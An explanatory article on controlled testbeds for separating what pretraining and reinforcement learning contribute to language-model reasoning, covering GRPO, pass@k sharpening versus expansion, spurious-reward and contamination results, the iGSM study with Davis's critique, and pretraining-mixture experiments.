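# Small controlled testbeds for separating what pretraining and reinforcement learning contribute to reasoning in language models

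## What pretraining and RL each do, and why their effects are hard to separate

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The strongest models now solve research-level mathematics this way, usually by first writing a *reasoning trace*, the chain of intermediate steps that leads to the answer. Developers train these models in several stages, and it is hard to say which stage gave a model its ability to reason. The answer matters to anyone with limited computing power, since what they use on one stage is not available for another. Because the question is so hard to settle on large models, some researchers study it in a *controlled testbed*. This is a domain, such as generated arithmetic or chess,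 where they set the data for the training stages under study and can check answers, and often single steps, exactly.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model reads trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it minimises

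$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The pretraining objective has no term for correctness. A model can still learn long division from pretraining, because that ability helps it predict the next line of a worked division, but it is trained to predict a page with a wrong sum in the same way as a page with a right one.

Many developers then add mid-training, which keeps the same training objective but narrows the data towards the tasks they care about. The model at this point is called the *base model*, and all later training is post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model again learns to predict the next token, now in worked examples of the answers its developers want. SFT on examples written by a stronger model is called distillation.

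Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the objective. In RL with verifiable rewards, the developer supplies questions and a program that checks answers, but no worked solutions. The model samples its own attempts, the program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training maximises the expected reward. Because the model learns from text it wrote itself at this stage, it is not obvious how RL could teach it to do anything it could not already do.

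RL does raise scores. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, skipped SFT and applied RL to a base model from the company DeepSeek, rewarding the final answer and its format but not the reasoning itself. The model's single-try accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps.

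### GRPO on one problem

The usual algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto choice.

Take one problem and let the model write eight answers. Suppose two are right. The rewards are then two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

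$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two right answers, weighted by 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, weighted by 0.58. Because all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, a muddled step in a right answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

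The algorithm also uses *clipping* to limit how much the model changes. It compares each token's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio has moved too far in the direction the update is pushing it (20% is a common limit), that token stops contributing to the update. Some versions also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model has a 2% chance of success per try, a group of eight contains at least one right answer about 15% of the time. At 0.01%, that happens about once in 1,250 groups. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) identifies this as the theoretical root of RL's limits, since a correct solution that the model never samples produces no reward. A rare success gets a large weight when it does occur. One right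 answer in eight has an advantage of +2.65, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right.

### Pass@k, sharpening and expansion

To find out whether RL taught a model something or only made it more reliable, researchers let it try many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

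$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of about 92%. If the chance is 0.01%, its pass@128 is only about 1%.

Suppose RL raises the model's success rate on the 2% problem to 80%. Users would notice, because the model is now forty times as likely to be right on the first try, but pass@128 rises only from 92% to almost 100%. This is called *sharpening*. Pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k hardly changes, because the model more reliably finds solutions it could already find. If RL had instead raised the success rate on the 0.01% problem to 80%, pass@128 would have risen from 1% to almost 100%. This is called *expansion*, because the model now solves problems it almost never solved before.

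The two cases differ in degree, and the boundary between them depends on k. With 100,000 tries, the 0.01% problem would also have counted as solvable from the start. No finite number of failures can distinguish a tiny chance of success from none, and 128 failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with any success rate up to about 2.3%. So a "new" ability in this literature is one that was out of practical reach before RL, at the k that the compute budget allowed.

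Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems, so two models' curves can cross. On a test of two problems, for example, a base model might have success rates of 20% and 2%, which average 11% at k = 1 and about 96% at k = 128. If RL raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% and lowers it on the harder one to zero, the average rises to 45% at k = 1 but falls to 50% at k = 128.

### The case that RL only sharpens

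Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that crossing in nearly every case they tested. For mathematics, they mainly used models from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that had applied GRPO directly to base models, training on problems from GSM8K and MATH. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each RL model with its own base on six benchmarks, ranging from the school word problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, and gave both models the same prompt without worked examples. The largest k was 128 on GSM8K, Minerva and the competition set MATH-500, and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC competitions.

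The RL models led with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and then passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL models known for their AIME results, started further ahead, by nearly 30 points, but their base models overtook them too. The same pattern appeared in mathematics with pictures and in programming, including on 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, though the starting models for programming had already been through some post-training.

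The authors also ran RL themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 training problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and 821 held-out ones.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| GRPO, step 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| GRPO, step 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
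| GRPO, step 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

These numbers are stronger evidence that RL doesn't expand what a model can do than that RL shrinks it. At step 150, the model's held-out pass@1 had more than doubled, while its pass@256 had fallen by less than a point. Across six RL algorithms, held-out pass@256 ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, compared with 69.1 for the base model. The larger losses came later, while pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on held-out problems. The model seems to have overfit to the 2,000 training problems, which is due as much to long training on little data as to RL.

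Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model could already produce the RL model's solutions. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, the RL model solved 20 problems, and the base model solved all but one of those. They also took two AIME problems and measured how well the base model predicted the RL model's answers, using *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The RL model's answers fell within the range of what the base model was most likely to write. This last test is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over the whole answer. If one decisive token in a thousand-token answer had a probability of one in a million under the base model,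 perplexity would rise by just 1.4%, but the base model would be a million times less likely to write that answer.

Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would reach a pass@1024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME questions that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 behaved much as before. They also read the traces behind rare successes. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one sound trace, as did 5 of 6 problems from the filtered AIME set, excluding one unclear case.

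They also found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every k, so pass@k can be used to detect an expansion in what a model can solve. They argue that RL fails to produce this expansion because pretraining confines its search. Of the vast number of possible token sequences, nearly all those far from what the base model would write are nonsense and earn no reward, so RL reinforces sequences close to what the base model already writes. They limit this claim to current methods and leave open whether far more RL would change the result.

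The same pattern still appears in smaller reports. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes RL on the newer Qwen3-14B that raised pass@1 by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633.

### The opposing view

Guo and colleagues described their result as the emergence of new reasoning patterns. But their headline figure is pass@1, which rises under both sharpening and expansion, and they also credit pretrained models with substantial potential for complex reasoning. Better evidence for expansion has to come from pass@k at large k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that RL combines sub-tasks the base model could already solve into reasoning paths it lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RL stalls at the base model's boundary but argues that a suitable ordering of problems can move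 that boundary. Earlier, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that RL composes old skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues (2025) reported sudden breakthroughs on some problems and failure on others. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated and lists many papers on the sharpening side.

### Why large models cannot settle it

One obstacle to separating the two effects is the pretraining data. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The developers did not deliberately add synthetic text, but they noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they concluded that the base model had been trained on a large volume of reasoning traces. So the best-known example of reasoning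 from "pure" RL began with a model that had already learned from a great deal of reasoning. To find out whether RL created the model's habit of checking its work or strengthened one learned from the web, someone would have to pretrain the model again without those pages.

Nobody does that at full scale, let alone several times with different amounts of RL on top. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) give this cost as a reason for using chess instead. They add that language model evaluations usually check only the final answer, which leaves the individual reasoning steps largely opaque.

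Results on Qwen models show how misleading a gain after RL can be. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using correct rewards and then progressively worse substitutes. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 points when only answers matching a *wrong* label were rewarded, and 21.4 points when rewards were random. The same spurious rewards mostly had no effect or lowered accuracy on Llama and on OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

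A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the gain must come from something the model already had. Part of what it had was a tendency to write Python code mid-solution, even though it could not run the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before RL and in over 90% after RL with spurious rewards, and its answers with code were right far more often than those without. Forcing each answer to open with a sentence saying it would use Python raised the score by 15 points without any training.

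Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, which upsets the balance between upward and downward updates that would otherwise cancel on average. Once a token's probability has fallen 20% below its old value, updates that would lower it further stop counting, while those that raise it still count. The reverse applies once it has risen 20% above its old value. But a token that starts at 90% can never rise that far, because probabilities stop at 100%. Only the lower limit affects such a token, so on balance its probability drifts upwards, and whatever the model already strongly preferred becomes more frequent. When the researchers switched clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared and runs went up or down by chance. In the revised abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*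 recommends spurious rewards as a routine control.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected a simpler explanation, that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set published after Qwen2.5, the word-for-word rate was zero for both models. They then repeated the RL experiment on randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no corpus could contain. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, past what the researchers took to be the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's arithmetic.

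Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that memorisation is too simple an explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles about operations, where the same truncation test found no sign of memorisation. Random rewards still raised its score from 27.2% to 53.6%, and wrong rewards raised it to 60.8%, compared with 82.4% for correct ones. On logic puzzles that the model almost never solved, correct rewards raised its score from 1.5% to 42.6% and random ones raised it to 10.2%, while wrong ones left it at zero. On their account, bad rewards help when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. Follow-up work has not settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the Qwen gains to memorisation shortcuts inside the network, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies the role of clipping on training data that the researchers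 believe Qwen had not seen.

This also affects the argument about sharpening. Most of the mathematical models that Yue and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and their benchmarks include MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, which Qwen can partly recite. A base model that has memorised a solution will produce it if sampled enough times, and a human reader will find the reasoning sound. Some of the base models' high scores at large k may therefore be recall. The results on Llama and on programming problems make it unlikely that recall explains the whole pattern, but how much of the Qwen curves it explains is unknown.

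### What attribution requires

*Attribution* means saying which training stage caused a behaviour. It is a counterfactual claim about whether the behaviour would change if one stage changed and the others stayed fixed. Let $S(d, r)$ be a model's score after pretraining on data $d$ and RL of amount $r$. The effect of RL on that model is $S(d, r) - S(d, 0)$, which anyone with a base model and its RL version can measure, as Yue and colleagues did. The effect of the pretraining data is $S(d, r) - S(d', r)$, where $d'$ is some other corpus. Measuring this effect requires a second pretraining run, and the measurement is missing for large models.

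The effects of pretraining and RL are hard to separate because the stages interact. Suppose a model pretrained without any worked fraction problems scores 0% on fractions, and RL leaves it there. With worked problems in its pretraining data, it scores 5%, and RL raises that to 60%. RL adds 55 points if the data includes worked problems, and including them adds 60 points if the model also gets RL. These contributions sum to far more than the total gain of 60 points, so there is no single answer to which stage taught the model fractions. A researcher who had only the second model would see the 55-point gain and could easily credit RL with all of it.

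A testbed has to supply the missing runs. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes one built around problems generated from known elementary operations, reasoning that a program can parse step by step, and data that the researcher sets separately for each stage. Because the problems are generated, the researcher can specify how a test problem is *out-of-distribution*, or different from the training data, for instance in needing more steps than any training example. Parsing catches right answers reached by wrong steps. Setting the data separately keeps test problems out of training. The models must also be small enough to train many times. Shen and colleagues could run 36 combinations of pretraining and RL only because their largest chess model has a billion parameters.

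Not every study has all of this. In some, researchers take an existing language model and invent a task that its corpus is very unlikely to contain. This gives them control of post-training and a clean test, but they can only guess which related skills the model already had.

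## Generated school arithmetic and the objection that it is not about language models

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated all of their model's training data so that they could control it. Part 2.1 of the *Physics of Language Models* series describes iGSM, a program that writes school word problems with worked solutions, and a small model trained only on this data. The study did not use RL, so it cannot show what RL adds. It matters here because later testbeds adopted its method of generating problems and added RL training, and because a detailed criticism of it also applies to much of the later work.

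### How iGSM builds a problem

The program first chooses a small hierarchy, such as habitats, animals and organs, and links items in neighbouring layers. Each link is a quantity that a sentence can state, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh. Other quantities, such as the total number of organs in each marsh, are not stated but follow from the hierarchy.

Next the program draws a *dependency graph*, a set of arrows showing which quantities are needed to compute which others. The arrows never form a loop, so the quantities can always be computed in some order. The program first builds the part of the graph that leads to the answer, with an exact number of arithmetic operations, and then adds quantities that the question does not need. It writes one sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds the question.

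*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. The problem states, in scrambled order, that each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each estuary has 2 walruses, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has.

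| Step | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | stated | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The problem has five operations, because stating or copying a number counts as one. The walruses don't affect the answer, so the worked solution leaves them out. Every solution in the training data likewise includes only the steps needed to reach the answer.

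Working modulo 23 means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16 and 336 becomes 14. Without this reduction, twenty random additions and multiplications would soon produce enormous numbers, and a model that had traced the dependencies correctly might still get the answer wrong through a slip in long multiplication. With 23 possible values there are only 529 products to learn, which a small model can memorise. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in the ICLR version of *Physics of Language Models* that their conclusions would also hold modulo 2003.

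In the easier of Ye and colleagues' two datasets, training problems have up to 15 operations and test problems have up to 23. In the harder one, the limits are 21 and 32. To keep the model from succeeding by recall, they reduced each solution to a template by removing the numbers and names, then split the templates so that none appeared in both training and testing.

### What the model learned to do

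The main model is a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters and a newer way of encoding word order. On the easier dataset, it trained for 100,000 training steps with 512 sequences of 768 tokens per step. In total, it saw about 39 billion tokens of freshly generated problems. A parser then checked the model's solutions and accepted a solution only if every step in it was right.

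Ye and colleagues report 99.9% accuracy on new problems with up to 15 operations, and 99.1% on those with exactly 15. Accuracy was 91.8% at 20 operations and 76.8% at 23, lengths that did not appear in the training data. On the harder dataset, accuracy was 99.4% at 21 operations and 82.8% at 32.

Scores at a fixed problem length are more informative than the average because the generator favours short problems. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a similar model to answer without showing any steps, it got 87.6% of the in-distribution problems right, but only 24.7% of those with 15 operations.

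The model's correct solutions to ordinary test problems were also short, with an average of 0.00 unneeded operations. Ye and colleagues took this as a sign that the model plans before it writes, since each problem's sentences come in random order and nothing in the text marks which ones are irrelevant.

### Probing the internal states

To look for such a plan, they used *probing*. At each layer, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind nearly all language models) represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers while the model stays frozen. If it succeeds on new problems, the model has computed that property, or something very close to it. Each property here concerned a particular quantity, so the researchers added that quantity's name to the end of the text and let the probe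 slightly adjust how the network takes in words. They ran the same probes on an untrained network to check that the probe was not computing the properties itself.

One probe predicted whether the answer depended on a given quantity, using the model's state after the question but before the first step of the solution. It was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. Another probe predicted whether one quantity depended on another before the question appeared. It was right about 99% of the time, compared with 83% for always answering "no".

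A hidden state can contain information that does not affect what the model writes, so high probe scores do not establish that the model uses a plan. The model's errors are better evidence that it does. Ye and colleagues changed the question in finished problems to ask for a different quantity, which occasionally led the model to include a superfluous step. The first probe was right about 93% to 96% of the time over all quantities in these problems, but only 32% to 49% of the time on the superfluous ones. In most cases, the hidden state had already marked the superfluous quantity as needed before the model wrote anything. This is still a correlation. A causal test would require altering the hidden state and checking whether the solution changed accordingly.

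Depth mattered too. A network with 20 narrow layers solved 87.4% of the 32-operation problems, while one with 4 wide layers and about twice as many parameters solved 27.3%. Probes on the early layers could identify needed quantities close to the question in the graph, but only probes on later layers could reliably identify distant ones. This is consistent with the network tracing dependencies a little further back at each layer.

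Ye and colleagues could trace these behaviours to the training data more confidently than anyone can for a model trained on the web, but all their scores measure the effects of pretraining alone.

### Davis's objections

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a review days later, *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (Davis, 2024). He calls the experiments almost entirely irrelevant to how large language models handle school mathematics. His objections vary a good deal in strength, depending on whether they concern performance on natural problems or the mechanism a transformer learns from this kind of data.

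Davis first points out that the sentences in iGSM are nonsense. One published problem is about the number of grapes in each Parmesan cheese. The arithmetic has no connection to the world either. In iGSM, seven children with 20 cookies each have 2 cookies between them. Real school problems, such as those in GSM8K, are short stories in which things change. When a farmer sells milk, the reader has to infer that the farmer now has less milk and more money, and that milking the cows twice a day is no reason to double anything. Ye and colleagues left common sense out on purpose. But they open their abstract with language models' near-perfect scores on GSM8K and promise to study how the models solve such problems. Davis is right that iGSM cannot show how models solve problems like those in GSM8K.

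The objection is much weaker against the claims about mechanism, because a transformer that learned to trace dependencies between cheeses and grapes still learned to trace dependencies. Davis anticipates this reply and asks why, in that case, the researchers did not use bare equations modulo 23. He adds that a paper presented in those terms would not have prompted the review. The words do require the model to learn categories from many problems, since no single problem includes the fact that an ileum is an organ. But arbitrary labels could have worked just as well, and would have led to fewer claims about school mathematics.

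Another complaint is that every sentence has the same form, in which the number of each X's Y equals some combination of other quantities. Ye and colleagues call the data highly diverse and estimate at least 7 billion solution templates for problems with 15 operations and 90 trillion for those with 21. Davis calls this the reverse of the truth, because any standard collection of word problems has far more varied language. Davis is right about the language, but ruling out memorised templates depends on the variety of graphs, which is large enough, especially as the test templates were kept out of training.

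Davis also finds the 99% accuracy unsurprising, because there are only 1,587 possible sums, differences and products modulo 23 and a handful of sentence forms. That seems fair for problems like those in training, and the size of the training set strengthens the objection. Davis could not find that size, but the settings in the paper's appendix imply more than 50 million problems.

Davis argues that "out of distribution" means only "longer" in the harder tests. A classifier trained to tell cats from toasters would be working out of distribution in the same unimpressive sense if it could also tell dogs from blenders. Davis understates the test by describing it as going from 15 operations to 21, because 21 was the training limit of the harder dataset and testing went up to 32. Davis also doesn't discuss the changed questions, on which the model scored 91.6% for problems originally built with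 20 operations. But Davis is right about scope. Ye and colleagues showed that the model can chain more steps of a familiar kind, but not that it can handle a new kind of step or a new way of presenting the problem, so their phrase "truly learn some reasoning skill" suggests more than they tested.

The objection is that the network is a transformer but not a language model. Davis reserves that term for networks trained on vast and varied text, and holds that training data shapes behaviour at least as much as architecture does. Whether the term applies to a network that predicts the next word of a tiny artificial language is a matter of taste. The point about training data matters more, because it limits what one can infer from a failure. If a small network trained only on iGSM cannot do something, a large model might still have learned it from other data. Successes carry over better, and Davis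 grants that if this system can do something, a large language model might be able to do it too.

Some of the objections do concern mechanism, and their strength varies. Davis argues that evidence of an early list of needed quantities adds nothing to the finding that solutions are short, because a system could not reliably write the shortest solution without first working out all of it. This does not follow, because a model could avoid useless steps by picking a useful next step each time and leaving the rest of the list until later. The probes added information by showing that the list was mostly there from the start.

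Davis is more convincing on the model's tracking of dependencies that the question does not need. The measurement remains valid, but it gives little support to Ye and colleagues' claim that this skill goes beyond what the training data required and may be an early sign of general intelligence. The model was trained to predict the next token, including the tokens of the problem itself. Since the definitions are never circular, tracking dependencies rules out some of the names that could come next. When the question comes last, tracking them all is also useful preparation for any question.

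The paper also claims to explain the model's mistakes, and Davis objects that it only describes what kind they are and when they arise. The objection is largely right, because a wrong entry in the hidden state still needs explaining. On depth, Davis takes the claim to imply that a network of fixed depth could never write a long proof, and thinks it has no content once Ye and colleagues deny that each step of reasoning needs its own layer. But their result is about choosing steps that the model does not write down. They say that a model that wrote out its search would need less depth, and Davis's objection does not remove the gap between 27% and 87%.

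Davis has no criticism of the shortest solutions, and calls the result well supported, accurately stated and rather interesting.

### What changed afterwards

Ye and colleagues do not seem to have answered Davis directly. The conference version does not change the generator or the main claims, but two of its additions bear on the review. In the footnote about 2003, they defend the modulus as a way of separating reasoning from arithmetic, which is sensible for a study of mechanism but does not make the problems more natural. They also remark that the longer test problems need more operations than the training problems but have about as many tokens. This answers part of the complaint about length, since the model had to handle deeper reasoning and not simply more text.

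Ye and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that iGSM may be very different from the data used to train modern language models. They reply that future models will train on more synthetic mathematics, and that GPT-4 and GPT-4o made the same errors as their small model, computing unnecessary quantities or quantities whose inputs had not yet been computed. This comparison is suggestive at best, because those two categories cover most of the ways to go wrong on such a problem. Despite the paper's caveat, the conference slide for *Physics of Language Models* attributes the results to "LLMs" and says that they find the shortest solution "like Humans".

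### Retraining the model on different solutions

Puduppully and colleagues further challenged the results in September 2026. They followed the published recipe for the easier dataset and scored answers and steps separately.

| Operations | Ye and colleagues: all steps valid | Puduppully and colleagues: answer right | Puduppully and colleagues: answer right and steps valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
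| 20 | 91.8% | 83.3% | 77.0% |
| 23 | 76.8% | 58.0% | 39.7% |

The retrained model also solved problems longer than any in its training, but much less reliably. Doubling the training raised accuracy on these longer problems only to 41.3%. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since two runs of the same recipe differed by about ten points in answer accuracy at 23 operations. The size of the gain on longer problems is therefore less certain than it appears from the original numbers.

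At 23 operations, 31.6% of the retrained model's correct answers came with invalid steps, and in about half of those solutions the errors were visible only by comparison with the problem. Usually the model had used the wrong quantity but still reached the right answer, either because that quantity happened to have the right value or because a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values. The small modulus does no harm when a parser checks every step, as it did for Ye and colleagues, but any study that scored only the answers would overstate how well a model reasons.

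They also did a second pretraining run with different data, which attribution requires. When the worked solutions in the training data computed every quantity in the problem, the share of the model's 15-operation solutions with no unnecessary computation fell from 99.9% to 40.2%. Because 37.8% of the problems had no unnecessary quantities, the model had almost entirely stopped leaving them out. Its preference for short solutions therefore came from the examples. Imitation doesn't fully explain its ability to produce them, because the model still has to work out which quantities each new problem needs.

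The model may work out which quantities it needs partly without the question. The generator builds each problem around the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, so the text contains clues to what the question will be. Puduppully and colleagues repeated the test in which the question is changed afterwards. Among correct solutions to problems built with 20 operations, the share with a superfluous step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in larger problems with more to leave out. Nearly all the extra steps belonged to the original chain, as if the model were still answering the original question.

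They conclude that short solutions alone do not establish planning, because the standard test does not distinguish a model that plans from one that always computes towards the quantity that nothing else depends on. This simpler rule does not fully explain the short solutions, though. In the easy example that Ye and colleagues print, another sentence uses the quantity that the question asks for, so a model following the rule would compute past the answer. Even with changed questions, more than 90% of the correct solutions contained nothing unnecessary. The result that Davis accepted still describes what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence that the model plans its solution to fit the question than either Davis or Ye and colleagues took it to be.

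## Choosing the pretraining mixture and then applying RL

Ye and colleagues trained on a single source of data and did not use RL. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models from scratch on mixtures of several sources and then applied RL. This let them vary the pretraining data, repeat the same RL and compare the results.

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained nearly all of them on two open collections of mathematical documents, FineMath-3+ and Algebraic-Stack, plus question-and-answer datasets. They varied the proportions of the question-and-answer datasets and sometimes repeated one up to eight times. In the main runs, the RL questions came from the GSM8K training set, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

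### How the format marks the source

The three main question-and-answer datasets present their solutions in different ways.

| Dataset | Problems | Form of the solutions | Model that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | a Python function, always with the same name, that opens by repeating the question | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B |
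| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | ordinary prose with a boxed answer | Llama-3.1-405B |

Zhao and colleagues could track each source's share of the model's answers throughout RL by searching for strings such as TinyGSM's function name. An answer that contains that name almost certainly imitates TinyGSM. This method is less reliable for OpenMathInstruct2, because they attributed any answer without recognisable code to that dataset, and a model could also have learned to write prose from FineMath-3+.

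The formats also require different work from the model, because the researchers scored answers in code by running the code and taking its output. A model that writes Python only has to set up the calculation, while one that writes prose also has to do the arithmetic.

### Which format survives

After a 150-million-parameter model was pretrained on all three datasets, RL made it write almost exclusively in TinyGSM's format within one pass through the GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose fastest during the same period. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers improved by about 5 points, but pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training, so the model had become more reliable but its answers less varied.

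A simplified version of RL shows why the takeover can be so fast. Suppose each round keeps only the right answers and trains the model to imitate them. If the model writes formats A and B with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and they are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, then after one round

$$\frac{p'_A}{p'_B}=\frac{p_A}{p_B}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

If one format starts at a 28% share and another at 62%, but the first is correct twice as often, the first overtakes the second in two rounds and is 29 times as common after six.

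On this account the most accurate format should win, and in most of the 150-million-parameter runs it did. But there were exceptions.

| Question-and-answer data | Winner at 150 million parameters | Winner at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | TinyGSM code | prose |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | prose |
| TinyGSM and 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
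| TinyGSM and 8 × OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code | – |

With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining mixture, the small model began RL writing 62% of its answers in that dataset's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's format became dominant. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and answers in TinyGSM's format were again more accurate, yet OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant. Accuracy ended up lower than in the four-copy run and declined further late in training, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure mode of RL. The same format became dominant in each case when they used GRPO, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Only the pretraining data differed between the four-copy and eight-copy runs, so the mixture determined which format RL amplified. It is less clear why, since neither the starting shares nor the starting accuracies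 predict the switch.

The 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets fits the simple account just as poorly. Prose was its least common format before RL, and TinyGSM code was its most accurate, but prose became dominant during RL. The larger model also finished with higher accuracy than the small one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, RL may have improved its accuracy in prose faster than in code, whereas the formula above holds $a$ and $b$ fixed.

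### What the RL settings change

Most of the runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. With the optional penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$, both algorithms train the model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts.

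Zhao and colleagues normally set the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001, and removing the penalty made little difference. At 0.01, PPO still favoured TinyGSM, but some prose answers remained. Pass@1 was about the same and pass@64 no longer fell. Even this penalty is small. Moving every answer into a format that the starting model uses 28% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.01 × ln(1/0.28), or about 0.013, equivalent to just over one percentage point of accuracy. The penalty should therefore preserve a second format only where that format is nearly as accurate as the first.

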